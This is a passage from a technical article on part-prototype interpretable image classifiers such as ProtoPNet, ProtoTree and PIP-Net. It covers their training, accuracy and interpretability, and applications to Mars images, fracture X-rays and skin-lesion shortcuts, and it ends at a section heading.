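The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two parts count. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all the photographs. Reducing it pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, calculated with the prototypes of all the other species, so reducing it pushes patches away from the wrong prototypes.

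With ε at 0.0001, the introduction's score of 3.954 against the clay-colored sparrow's head corresponds to a squared distance of 0.019, and its score of 1.447 against the Brewer's sparrow's head corresponds to 0.31. If these were the smallest distances for a training photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the photograph would add 0.019 to the cluster cost and −0.31 to the separation cost. Training would tend to shrink the 0.019 and enlarge the 0.31.

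During this stage, the weights in the final sum are fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. If a patch of a clay-colored sparrow closely matches a Brewer's prototype, the match therefore lowers the score for the correct species. This pushes the prototypes towards features that set a species apart, such as an unusual head pattern, and away from those that many species share.

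None of these costs requires a prototype to represent a part of the bird, such as its head or wing. The cluster cost is low as long as one of the 49 cells is close to one of the ten prototypes, and that cell can be full of water or twigs if this helps to predict the species. Chen and colleagues noticed that some prototypes represented background. The training patches closest to such a prototype usually come from several species, so their program can find and remove it automatically. This should work for a patch of sky, which might appear behind any bird. It would probably miss a background that appears with only one species in the training photographs, because all the closest patches would come from that species.

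ProtoPNet is also sensitive to how its loss terms are weighted. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard, Rudin and colleagues write that such models have proven difficult to train because small changes to settings like these affect the result so much. They found that ProtoPNet became much less sensitive to such changes when they replaced the straight-line distance between embeddings with one based on the angle between them.

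### Replacing prototypes with real patches

After the first stage, a prototype is still a list of numbers that need not match any photograph exactly. In the second stage, projection, the program searches every patch of every training photograph of the prototype's species for the one whose embedding is closest to the prototype, then replaces the prototype with that embedding. *ProtoPNet*, the code published with the paper, searches only the original photographs, not the altered copies added to enlarge the training set.

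Li and colleagues' earlier loss term R₁ only pulled prototypes towards real images, while projection makes them identical to the embeddings of real patches. ProtoPNet therefore doesn't need a decoder. A user who is shown a woodpecker's head as a prototype is seeing the patch whose embedding the model used in its comparison. If training returns to the first stage, the backbone changes and the prototypes no longer match their patches, so the program has to project them again before anyone uses the model.

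Moving the prototypes could also change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that if the model classified a photograph correctly before projection, it will give the same answer afterward, provided that the correct species was far enough ahead and several other conditions hold.

The main condition is that no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the closest patch of the photograph. In the theorem, the limit depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most 22% of that distance, and one of another species by slightly less than 18%. The closest patch must also lie within a distance of 0.71 of each prototype of the correct species. For every prototype of every species, the same patch must still be the closest after the prototype has moved. Every species must have the same number of prototypes. The weight between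 a prototype and its own species must be 1, and all other weights must be 0.

Under these conditions, projection can lower the total of the correct species, or raise the total of any other, by at most

Δ = *m* × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where *m* is the number of prototypes per species. The answer is therefore safe if the correct species was ahead by at least 2Δ. Chen and colleagues summarise this by saying that predictions do not change for examples the model classified correctly "with some confidence".

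With ten prototypes per species, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 whatever the value of δ. The correct species must therefore lead by at least 13.9 points, which makes it about a million times as likely as the runner-up. Leads of this size are possible in a model where a single head can score 6.5, but the theorem doesn't cover photographs with smaller leads, and there might be many of them. Strictly speaking, it also doesn't cover the first projection, because the weights between prototypes and other species are then −0.5 and not 0.

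The bound describes the worst case, in which every prototype moves in the most harmful direction. Most answers may well stay the same after projection even with much smaller leads, which anyone with the model can check by measuring its accuracy before and after projection. The theorem only concerns whether the answers stay the same. It gives no reason to think that a person would see in the patch what the prototype represented before it moved.

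### Removing the negative evidence

In the third stage, the program keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and adjusts only the weights in the final sum. There are 400,000 weights, one for each pair of a prototype and a species, and only 2,000 of them link a prototype to its own species. The program minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the size of the other 398,000, which pushes most of them from −0.5 to nearly 0. The problem is convex, so the program cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall.

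Chen and colleagues want these weights near zero to avoid explanations by elimination, in which a bird belongs to one species because it lacks the features of another. Weights of zero also make the explanation short enough to read, because the total for "red-bellied woodpecker" then depends on ten prototypes instead of all 2,000.

The procedure in the original paper does not restrict the final weights to positive numbers, although Elhadri and colleagues say it does. The penalty makes negative weights rare, but they do occur in the Mars classifier described below. When they occur, a user who sees only the species' own ten prototypes could be missing part of the calculation.

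### Cropping a picture for each prototype

A prototype is the embedding of one cell in the seven-by-seven grid. To show it as a picture, the program runs the source photograph through the trained model and computes the prototype's 49 scores, which form its activation map. It enlarges this map smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels, so that every pixel has a value. The picture is the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels with values in the top 5%.

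Five percent of the image is about 2,500 pixels. If they form a compact blob, the rectangle will be about 50 by 50 pixels, somewhat larger than a single cell. If the prototype matches both the head and the tail of the source bird, the rectangle must contain both and everything in between. The 5% is a convention and has no effect on the scores, so a different percentile would give a larger or smaller picture of the same prototype. The section "Whether the patches shown account for the decision" covers whether the pixels inside the rectangle produce the score.

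### Accuracy with and without prototypes

To find out how much accuracy a network loses by using prototypes, Chen and colleagues trained six backbones both as ProtoPNets and as ordinary networks. They used the same CUB photographs, cropped to the bird, for both versions and trained each network three times. The averages below are from 2019.

| Backbone | With prototypes | Ordinary network | Difference in points |
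|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes improved accuracy for the two weakest backbones and reduced it for the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, which fairly describes the whole table. But someone choosing a model would compare the best of each kind. The best ordinary network is 82.3% accurate and the best ProtoPNet 80.2%, so ProtoPNet makes about one more mistake in every 50 photographs.

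Adding the totals of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised the accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% that Chen and colleagues list for B-CNN, a strong ordinary model of the time that also used cropped images. They point out that the combined model still computes a sum of similarity scores. However, it has 30 prototypes per species instead of ten, so an explanation takes three times as long to read. Combining ordinary networks also tends to improve their accuracy, so the comparison would have been more informative if it had included three of them combined in the same way.

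Cropping also improved accuracy. On uncropped photographs, the three individual ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues tested reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, four to six points below the same backbones on cropped ones. Combined, they reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for MA-CNN, the best ordinary model in the comparison. Photographs taken in the field aren't already cropped to the bird, so the larger gap on uncropped photographs is perhaps more relevant. On a collection of car photographs, the prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, and a combination of three models reached 91.4%, compared with 92.8% for MA-CNN.

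Newer models with the same kind of backbone have improved on these figures only a little. *Diverse by Design* (2026) presents a model with a DenseNet-161 backbone and 2,000 prototypes, as in one of the 2019 models. It reaches 81.57% on CUB, or 81.69% when training also steers the prototypes towards the bird and away from the background. Chen and colleagues' DenseNet-161 reached 80.1% with prototypes and 82.2% without. The 2026 model was designed mainly to make prototypes more varied, and other recent models may well be more accurate, especially with newer backbones. Still, Elhadri and colleagues, who reviewed work up to 2025, list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people are less likely to use part-prototype models than opaque ones. They add that such models often take longer to process an image.

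The figures therefore give some support to the claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but only by a modest standard. ProtoPNet loses little accuracy compared with models on the same backbone, and is sometimes more accurate, but it loses more compared with the best model available.

### No measurement of interpretability

The table above covers only half of what ProtoPNet was meant to achieve, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how interpretable the model is. They mention existing methods that check how well the active regions of a network overlap with labelled concepts, but say that the standard data set lacks the fine distinctions that separate bird species. Instead, they examined the model's reasoning process, which they call "qualitatively similar" to that of people.

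The ProtoPNet paper's evidence consists of examples. For a photograph of a Florida jay, the three closest prototypes all show wings, and each matches the jay's wing. For a cardinal, all three show heads. The paper also shows the image patches closest to individual prototypes. For one prototype, they were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, for another, yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and for a third, gulls' feet. The paper reports that the closest patches generally show the same thing, but doesn't say how often, or make clear how the examples were chosen.

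Chen and colleagues also rank ProtoPNet above its rivals for the type of explanation it offers. Some rivals highlight the whole bird and others highlight its parts, whereas ProtoPNet highlights parts and shows a similar case for each. This accurately describes what the programs display, but Chen and colleagues ran no user study to test whether the similar cases help anyone understand the answer.

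CUB would have allowed at least one simple measurement, because *Diverse by Design* notes that it has labels for 15 body parts. *OPAL* (2026), which presents another prototype model, uses these labels to report how consistently each prototype matches the same body part across photographs, and whether it still does so after random noise is added. When its designers removed two components of the model, accuracy fell only slightly, but both scores became much worse. A model can therefore be accurate even if its prototypes match different body parts in different photographs. The section "Measures of interpretability and their disagreements" discusses such scores.

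### Searching photographs of Mars

NASA keeps tens of millions of images from planetary missions in a public archive, where a classifier helps users search by content. In *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Vasu, Lu and colleagues (2024) adapted ProtoPNet to sort photographs from the Curiosity rover into 19 classes, such as "wheel", "night sky" and "Sun", with ten prototypes for each. They planned to replace the archive's existing classifier with this model so that users could see the evidence for a label and report mistakes.

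Accuracy fell more than it had on the birds. Vasu and colleagues trained on earlier photographs and tested on 600 later ones, which matches how the archive would use the classifier. Adding prototypes lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 74.8% with a ResNet-18 backbone and from 81.3% to 75.1% with VGG-19. The archive only shows labels to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 90%. Among these labels, the ResNet-18 model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.0%, while the share of photographs without a label rose from 15.5% to 24.5%. Vasu and colleagues call the drop in accuracy minimal and consider it worth the benefits. For someone searching the archive, the missing labels may be the greater loss, since photographs without labels will not turn up.

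The prototypes did help explain some errors. When the model mislabelled a picture of the Sun as "night sky", the three closest prototypes showed empty sky. For a Sun picture that it labelled correctly, the main prototypes showed a bright round shape. A developer could reasonably guess that the model confused the two classes because both show a lot of empty sky, and could look for more varied training pictures.

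Another example involved the target that the rover photographs to calibrate its camera. Two of the four closest prototypes showed the target itself, and the other two showed the rocky ground behind it. The ground prototypes had weights of −0.45 and −0.44, close to the starting value of −0.5, so they counted against the correct label. Their high similarity makes sense, because the ground around the target does look like the rock in those prototypes. But a user who saw the four matches without their weights would wrongly take all of them as reasons for the answer.

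Vasu and colleagues also counted how often the closest prototypes came from the photograph's own class. For "night sky", the closest prototype came from that class in almost 80% of the photographs. For two classes of rock, only 10% to 15% of the photographs had any prototype from their own class among the closest matches. So even when the model labels one of these rocks correctly, the prototypes it ranks as most similar will mostly come from other classes.

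The ten prototypes of a class were also often near-copies. Those for "night sky" included at most about four different ones. Vasu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards variety, which made the "night sky" prototypes more diverse and raised test accuracy by about two points. The designers set the number of prototypes per class in advance, and ten was clearly too many in this case. ProtoTree and PIP-Net, covered in the next section, use far fewer.

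## ProtoTree and PIP-Net, with fewer prototypes and with medical images

ProtoPNet gives every class the same fixed number of prototypes, so its model for CUB has 2,000. Elhadri and colleagues attribute much of the redundancy among prototypes to this rule, because some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than single ones. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, give the example of the Prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, both mainly yellow. ProtoPNet must learn yellow feathers separately for each species, and anyone checking the whole model must look at both versions.

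ProtoPShare reduces the number of prototypes by training a ProtoPNet and then merging similar ones. With 400 prototypes, it was 74.7% accurate on CUB, about five percentage points below a ProtoPNet with the same backbone. ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net instead let classes share prototypes from the start of training.

### A tree of present-or-absent tests

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, introduced ProtoTree, a decision tree with one part-prototype at each node. The program goes right if it finds that part in the photograph and left if it doesn't. In one of their examples, a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye ends up at the leaf for the scarlet tanager. They compare the procedure to the game "Guess Who?", in which players ask yes-or-no questions to identify a face.

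The backbone produces a seven-by-seven grid of embeddings, as in ProtoPNet. At each node, the program finds the cell closest to the node's prototype and computes

presence = e^(−distance),

which is 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. During training, the program follows both branches at once. The right branch gets a weight equal to the presence score, and the left branch gets the remainder. If the red chest scores 0.9, the black wing 0.8 and the eye stripe 0.1, the tanager's leaf receives a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Each leaf has its own list of probabilities for the 200 species, and the program outputs the weighted average of these lists.

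A tree of height 9 has 512 leaves and 511 internal nodes, each with one prototype. After training, most leaves either strongly favour one species or favour none. The program deletes the leaves where no species has a probability above 1%, along with the nodes that no longer lead anywhere, which leaves about 202 prototypes. It then projects each prototype onto the closest training patch, as ProtoPNet does. On CUB, these two steps changed the average accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points.

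The finished program can also skip the averaging and follow only the path with the highest weight. It then gives the same answer as with averaging for 99.9% of test photographs, and a user has to check 8.3 tests on average and never more than nine. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, count up to ten steps in the 511-node tree, perhaps because they include the leaf. They simplified it for their user studies because it overwhelmed people in pilots.

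Nauta and colleagues call the tree fully simulatable, meaning that a person could work through it and reach the same output. A person could follow the path through the tree if given the presence scores, but computing those scores requires running the backbone, which has millions of weights. ProtoTree greatly shortens the part of the calculation that ProtoPNet already showed, but leaves the backbone's computation unchanged.

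Some of its tests also have little to do with birds. One path to the white-breasted nuthatch included a match with a patch of sky. Another tree used a green leaf to tell the gray catbird from the black tern, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them. Nauta and colleagues reasonably consider it an advantage that users can see such biases. They also found that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes less clear than those near the bottom, probably because each has to divide many species into two groups. Every photograph passes through the top of the tree, so unclear prototypes there appear in a large share of the explanations.

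### Sharing without a tree

Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree can explain an answer solely by features that are absent. It might output "sparrow" because the bird has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, which is true of many other species. This is rare, because only one leaf in any such tree is reached through absences alone. But in a full tree of height 9, half of the leaves are reached through at least five absences out of nine, so many explanations would consist mainly of features the bird lacks.

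ProtoPool keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum. It has a shared pool of 202 prototypes and up to ten slots for each species. Each slot starts with equal probability on every prototype, and training gradually concentrates that probability on one. A loss term penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species. If every species fills its ten slots, about ten species share each prototype on average.

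ProtoPool also changes the similarity score. ProtoPNet uses the best match in the image, and ProtoPool subtracts the average over all cells from it. In one example the best match is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, so the score is 5.58. A prototype that matches sky everywhere in the picture would score close to zero, which steers training away from plain backgrounds.

ProtoPool was 85.5% accurate on CUB, compared with 82.2% for ProtoTree, both using a backbone pretrained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs. With a smaller backbone trained on general pictures, ProtoPool's accuracy was 80.3%. Some of ProtoTree's three-point lead over the original ProtoPNet, which also had a smaller backbone, therefore probably comes from the backbone and not the tree. TesNet reached 82.7% with 2,000 prototypes on the same smaller backbone as ProtoPool, which suggests that using as few prototypes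 as ProtoPool does still lowers accuracy slightly.

### A prototype for the sun and the dog

Having few prototypes can also make each one harder to understand. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, illustrate this with clip-art pictures that belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog and to another if they contain neither. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree encourage images of the same class to match the same prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, where a person would expect two. This is more likely when they can keep only a few prototypes. The labels would be correct, but a person looking at a dog would not guess that its prototype also stands for the sun.

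To avoid this, PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it uses any labels. Its backbone produces a finer grid than ProtoPNet's. In the more accurate version, with a ConvNeXt backbone, the grid is 26 by 26 and each cell holds 768 numbers, one for each prototype.

The program applies softmax, the function ProtoPNet uses to turn its totals into probabilities, to every cell, which makes the cell's 768 results add up to 1. With only three prototypes and the numbers 4, 1 and 0, the results would be 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If one prototype's number is clearly the highest for a patch, its result is therefore close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The program then takes each prototype's highest result across all cells as its presence score, which measures how clearly the part occurs somewhere in the image.

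In the first stage of training, the program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by changing the colours. Nauta and colleagues choose alterations that leave the two copies looking alike to a person. For each cell, the program multiplies the corresponding values from the two copies, adds up the products and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. The average over all cells is the alignment loss. With two prototypes, a single cell would contribute the following:

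| Values in the first copy | Values in the second copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.71 |

The loss is lowest when both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. If both split it evenly between the same two prototypes, the loss is still 0.69, even though their assignments are identical.

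The program could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. A second loss term prevents that by requiring each prototype to appear in every batch of training images. For each prototype, the program adds up the presence scores in the batch and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off near 1. A total of 0.01 gives a large loss, 1 a small one and 3 almost none. A prototype for something common, such as sky, can therefore appear often without rarer ones having to appear equally often.

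This brings human perception into PIP-Net's training, but only indirectly. The alignment loss compares a patch only with an altered copy of itself, so it trains the network to ignore changes of colour or position but does not directly train it to group the heads of two different sparrows together.

### A scoring sheet that can abstain

In the second stage, the program learns how much each prototype counts for each species and continues to adjust the prototypes. A species' total is the sum of the presence scores multiplied by their weights. If two prototypes have presence scores of 0.9 and 1.0 and weights of 3 and 5 for a species, they add 7.7 points to its total. No weight can be negative, so, unlike in ProtoPNet's Mars classifier, a match can never count against the label it appears under.

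The explanation is short only if most of the weights are zero, so during training the program replaces each total *t* with log(*t*² + 1) before computing the classification error. Raising the correct species' total from 10 to 20 adds only 1.38 to this value, while reducing a wrong species' total from 2 to 0 removes 1.61. Removing unnecessary weights therefore reduces the error more than enlarging weights that are already high. On CUB, 99.3% of the weights end up at zero, leaving about five nonzero weights per species. After training, the program outputs the plain totals.

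When the program finds no relevant prototype in an image, every class gets a total near zero. Nauta and colleagues treat this as the ability to abstain, or to output the equivalent of "I haven't seen this before". To test it, they trained a PIP-Net on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds and set thresholds so that it accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs as familiar. At those thresholds, it also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. A PIP-Net trained on birds accepted 1.1% of the cars and 8.1% of the cats and dogs.

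The design does not guarantee these good results. Softmax makes the 768 values in every cell add up to 1, even if the cell shows something the network has never encountered, so every patch must go to some prototype. The totals stay near zero only if unfamiliar patches go to prototypes that have no weight for any class. The CUB model has about 270 such prototypes, but it was not trained to send unfamiliar patches to them.

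### Counts, accuracy and purity

Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net with the earlier models on CUB. They also used the locations of body parts marked in the data set to calculate a measure they call purity. For each prototype, they took the ten images with the highest scores and checked how often the matching patch contained the same part, such as an eye or a wing. A purity of 1 means that all ten patches contained the same part.

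| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used for one photograph | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

PIP-Net has more than twice as many prototypes as ProtoTree or ProtoPool, but it finds only about ten relevant ones in a photograph, and about four of these count towards the species it outputs. This gives it the shortest explanation of a single answer in the table, though someone auditing the whole model would have less to read with ProtoTree or ProtoPool.

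The purity column supports the worry about the sun and the dog. Among the earlier models, the two with the fewest prototypes are also the least pure. ProtoTree's purity of 0.14 means that the patches closest to one of its prototypes usually show different parts of the bird, so a node that shows a wing may not pick out wings on other birds.

Much of PIP-Net's high purity depends on the backbone. With a ResNet, the family of backbones used in the earlier models, PIP-Net scores 0.65, which is clearly better than ProtoPNet's 0.46 but well below the 0.93 it reaches with ConvNeXt. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt helps because it processes images in patches from the beginning and has fewer possible prototypes. Labels also contribute more than one would expect from the "sun or dog" argument, since the purity of the ConvNeXt version was only 0.60 before the second stage of training.

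Low purity can be harmless, since some prototypes represent a colour or material, such as bright blue, that may occur on several body parts. High purity can also be misleading, because a prototype that always appears on heads has a purity of 1 whichever feature of the head it responds to. *Personalized Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on adapting PIP-Net to individual users, reports that people often encounter prototypes that don't represent a clear concept.

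The best estimate of PIP-Net's loss in accuracy comes from a collection of everyday images in 158 classes. PIP-Net labelled 85% of them correctly with 262 prototypes, and an ordinary ConvNeXt labelled 91% correctly. Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for this collection, so tuning might narrow the gap.

### Detectors with examples attached

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree store embeddings of real training patches and compare new patches with them. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains that each PIP-Net prototype is instead one channel in the last layer of the backbone, with no separate prototype layer. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) point out in *Birds look like cars* that PIP-Net also has no projection step. For each prototype, the user sees the training patches for which the channel gave its highest values.

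It is questionable whether this still counts as reasoning from stored cases. Replacing a stored head in ProtoPNet with another patch would change the model's scores, whereas PIP-Net's scores don't depend on which ten patches are chosen to illustrate a prototype. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which presents a different classifier for chest X-rays and compares it with PIP-Net, says that the ban on negative weights is meant to support case-based reasoning. The ban makes the sum easier to read, but PIP-Net still stores no cases.

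The difference affects the model's explanations more than its answers. Replacing ProtoTree's prototypes with real patches moved them by only 0.002 on average, so the tree had worked almost identically before, when they matched no photograph exactly. A set of ten patches may give a better idea of what a prototype responds to than the single patch ProtoPNet shows. If eight of the ten showed heads and two showed wings, a reader could see that the prototype was impure, which a single patch of a head would not reveal.

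PIP-Net is therefore closer to a checklist of learned features than to a file of past cases, and Nauta and colleagues' term "scoring sheet" fits it well. The presence scores and weights in its explanation are the ones that produced the output. The pictures are illustrations added after training, and a reader has to infer from them what each feature is. In the introduction's terms, the sum is inherently interpretable, but the pictures work more like a post-hoc explanation of each prototype.

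### Fractures and the surgeon's eye

The case for such models is strongest in medicine, where a doctor may want to check the reason for a label before acting on it. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net to find fractures in hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. The training labels showed only whether each image contained a fracture, not where it was.

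The hip model was 94.0% accurate with 99 prototypes. The ankle model was 77.3% accurate with 29 prototypes, and it found between two and three of them in a typical image. With help from a trauma surgeon, Nauta and colleagues compared the prototypes with the medical literature. The ankle model's most frequent prototype picked out fractures of the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg. It responded most strongly to Weber B fractures, the most common type, and less strongly to Weber C. Another prototype lay at the lower end of the shin bone, on the inner side of the ankle, where fractures are also common.

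The hip model was harder to interpret. Its most important prototype for "fracture" always appeared where the head of the thigh bone meets the socket, although the fracture was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in these patches might be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age and would make a fracture more likely. That would be a real medical association, but a doctor who saw the prototype might assume that the model had located a break. A few lower-weighted prototypes in the ankle model lay on soft tissue that seemed medically irrelevant.

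Inspecting the prototypes also revealed problems with the data. One ankle prototype represented casts and splints, so the hospital's collection still contained follow-up images that the researchers had meant to exclude. In a public collection of bone X-rays, a prototype for metal parts appeared in an image mislabelled "normal". Finding such errors doesn't require the prototypes to be good evidence for a diagnosis, and it may be the most dependable use of the method so far.

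### Coloured patches on benign lesions

Nauta and colleagues also trained PIP-Net to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They chose a data set with a known shortcut. About half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a coloured patch for calibrating the colours, and none of the photographs of malignant ones do. A model can label many images correctly just by detecting the patch.

PIP-Net was 94.1% accurate on the test images. This overstates how well it performed, because 88% of the images were benign, and a program that always output "benign" would have been 88% accurate. PIP-Net correctly classified 97.7% of the benign lesions but only 67.0% of the malignant ones.

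The researchers then pasted coloured patches into the malignant test images. The model labelled only 9.1% of these images correctly and called nearly all the rest benign. In a clinic, a calibration patch could have led to a missed cancer. Of the model's prototypes, 43 were related to the coloured patches, meaning that at least a fifth of their matches overlapped with a patch.

Since every prototype adds its own non-negative amount to a total, anyone can remove its influence by setting its weights to zero. No retraining is necessary. After the researchers did this for the patch prototypes, the results were:

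| Test images | Correct before removal | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant, without patches | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with pasted patches | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Removing the prototypes undid most of the damage with almost no drawback. On benign images with patches, the average number of relevant prototypes fell from 13.6 to 2.6, and the remaining ones were enough to give the correct label. But pasting in a patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 69.3% to 65.7%. Either the patches covered a useful part of the image or some of the remaining prototypes still responded to them a little.

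This experiment is good evidence that a person can correct a shortcut in PIP-Net after finding it. It is weaker evidence that people would find one, because the researchers already knew about the patches and used existing outlines of them to identify the prototypes. Nauta and colleagues argue that a person could have identified these prototypes by eye, since the model has little more than a hundred relevant prototypes.

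A shortcut in the hip model supports them, because they did find this one by looking. Of the 42 prototypes for "fracture", 20 responded only to a particular view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Such patients are very likely to have a broken hip. When the researchers disabled these prototypes, the model scored both classes zero for about half of the images with that view. For those images, it had relied entirely on the type of image. Disabling the prototypes therefore exposed the problem without solving it, although a doctor would probably prefer no answer to one based on the camera angle.

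### Feedback and doctors' markings during training

ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli and colleagues presented in 2023, handles shortcuts by retraining the model. A user flags misleading prototypes in the explanations, and an additional loss term discourages the model from relearning them. Retraining can also change the backbone, so the model may learn to use better evidence, which the hip model could not do. Elhadri and colleagues say the intended result is better performance on new data, but warn that misleading or malicious feedback can corrupt the model. Even with honest feedback, accuracy can fall if the features that predict the label aren't the ones people expect.

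Both approaches depend on a person recognising the shortcut in a picture, which is easy when the shortcut is a coloured disc. It would be much harder to recognise a slight difference in contrast between images from two X-ray machines, which might affect a prototype that seems to show ordinary bone.

IAIA-BL, a model for mammograms that Barnett and colleagues published in 2021, uses medical knowledge earlier, during training. It adds a loss term to ProtoPNet based on detailed markings that experts made on the images. The markings show which regions the model should or should not use, so it doesn't have to learn this from labels alone. This addresses a known weakness, since Elhadri and colleagues report that part-prototype models in medicine have trouble capturing the relevant region and often learn irrelevant prototypes.

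Nauta and colleagues say that having doctors mark images is complex, slow and expensive, and often not feasible. Their own method needs only one label per image and a person to review the prototypes afterwards. The markings also specify only a location, so a model that uses the right part of a mammogram could still respond to the wrong property of the tissue there.

### Bird photographs among the X-rays

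Abstaining could matter most in a clinic, for instance when someone uploads the wrong kind of image. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on the skin-lesion photographs and on the public collection of bone X-rays, then gave them bird photographs from CUB. Even with thresholds more favourable to PIP-Net than the original 95%, the models accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar on average, and they never abstained from a decision.

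Baniecki and Biecek present this as a failure to reproduce the original results. The two tests differ, because Nauta and colleagues trained their models on pets, birds and cars. Abstaining may work when the training and test images are both everyday photographs but fail for medical models. Learning only to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones may not have required a model to distinguish feathers from bone. But a photograph of a bird is very different from an X-ray, and a hospital could not rely on a safeguard that fails to detect such a difference.

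The result also fits the way softmax works. Each patch of the bird has to go to some prototype, and in these models that prototype evidently often had a weight. The hip model produced totals of zero only for X-rays whose main prototypes the researchers had switched off. The patches still went to those prototypes, which no longer counted. Patches from a new kind of image may instead go to prototypes that do count. A total of zero from PIP-Net is therefore informative, but a confident answer does not show that the image was familiar.

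### Why few people use these models

Elhadri and colleagues searched for all papers from 2019 to 2025 that cite ProtoPNet, found 1,395, and kept 53 that deal with part-prototype models and appeared at leading venues. Of these, 42 are about images, four about sequences and two about text. Graphs, sound, video, combined images and language, and other combinations of data have one paper each. Most of the 53 present new methods, and only three are analyses.

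The number of papers rose until 2023 and then fell. Elhadri and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the open problems may have slowed research, but they also mention other possible reasons, such as incomplete records and several surveys that appeared in 2023. Their list of venues contains no specialist medical journals, so they probably missed some clinical work.

They give several reasons, besides accuracy and speed, why people rarely choose these models. Training has several stages and many settings that need careful adjustment. Training the same model again can produce different prototypes, so two copies with similar accuracy may give different reasons for the same label. If a hospital updated its model, its doctors might have to learn a new set of prototypes.

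Image size is another obstacle. Most backbones take images of about 224 by 224 pixels, but a mammogram has millions of pixels and a scanned tissue slide can have billions. Shrinking such an image could remove the detail that a doctor would want a prototype to show.

Elhadri and colleagues also note that the specialists who would use the models rarely give feedback during development or take part in evaluations, which are expensive to run. The models also lack convenient interfaces, they note. They list proposed remedies for problems with prototypes, training and new types of data, but found that none of the 53 papers they reviewed addresses safety and use in practice.

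## Experiments in which the model's similarity departs from ours

Anyone who reads a "this looks like that" explanation assumes that the network found two patches alike for roughly the reason they look alike to the reader. For example, a surgeon who switches off a prototype because it shows a plaster cast assumes that the network was matching the cast too. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) states the reader's assumption as a condition and shows that ProtoPNet can fail to meet it.

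### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that for ProtoPNet to be interpretable, the network must give two image patches a high similarity score whenever a person finds them similar, and only then.

The argument for this condition starts from how people explain themselves to each other. Pointing at two bird heads explains a decision only to someone who finds the heads alike for the same reasons as the person pointing. If the network's similarity score depends on something else, the user would have to understand the embeddings behind it, which people cannot interpret.

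The condition concerns only whether the network and the person agree, not why. If every red-eyed bird in a collection also had a striped face, a network that matched stripes and a person who matched red eyes would agree on every picture. Only a picture with one feature and not the other would reveal the difference. Both of Hoffmann and colleagues' tests create such pictures by changing something that matters to the network but hardly matters to a person.

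Taken literally, the condition is very strict. An expert birdwatcher can tell apart two birds' heads that look alike to a beginner, and the beginner can still learn from the expert's explanations. So a few disagreements between a network and its users don't make the network uninterpretable. The size of the disagreements and whether a user could notice them matter more.

### A head prototype that matches a stomach

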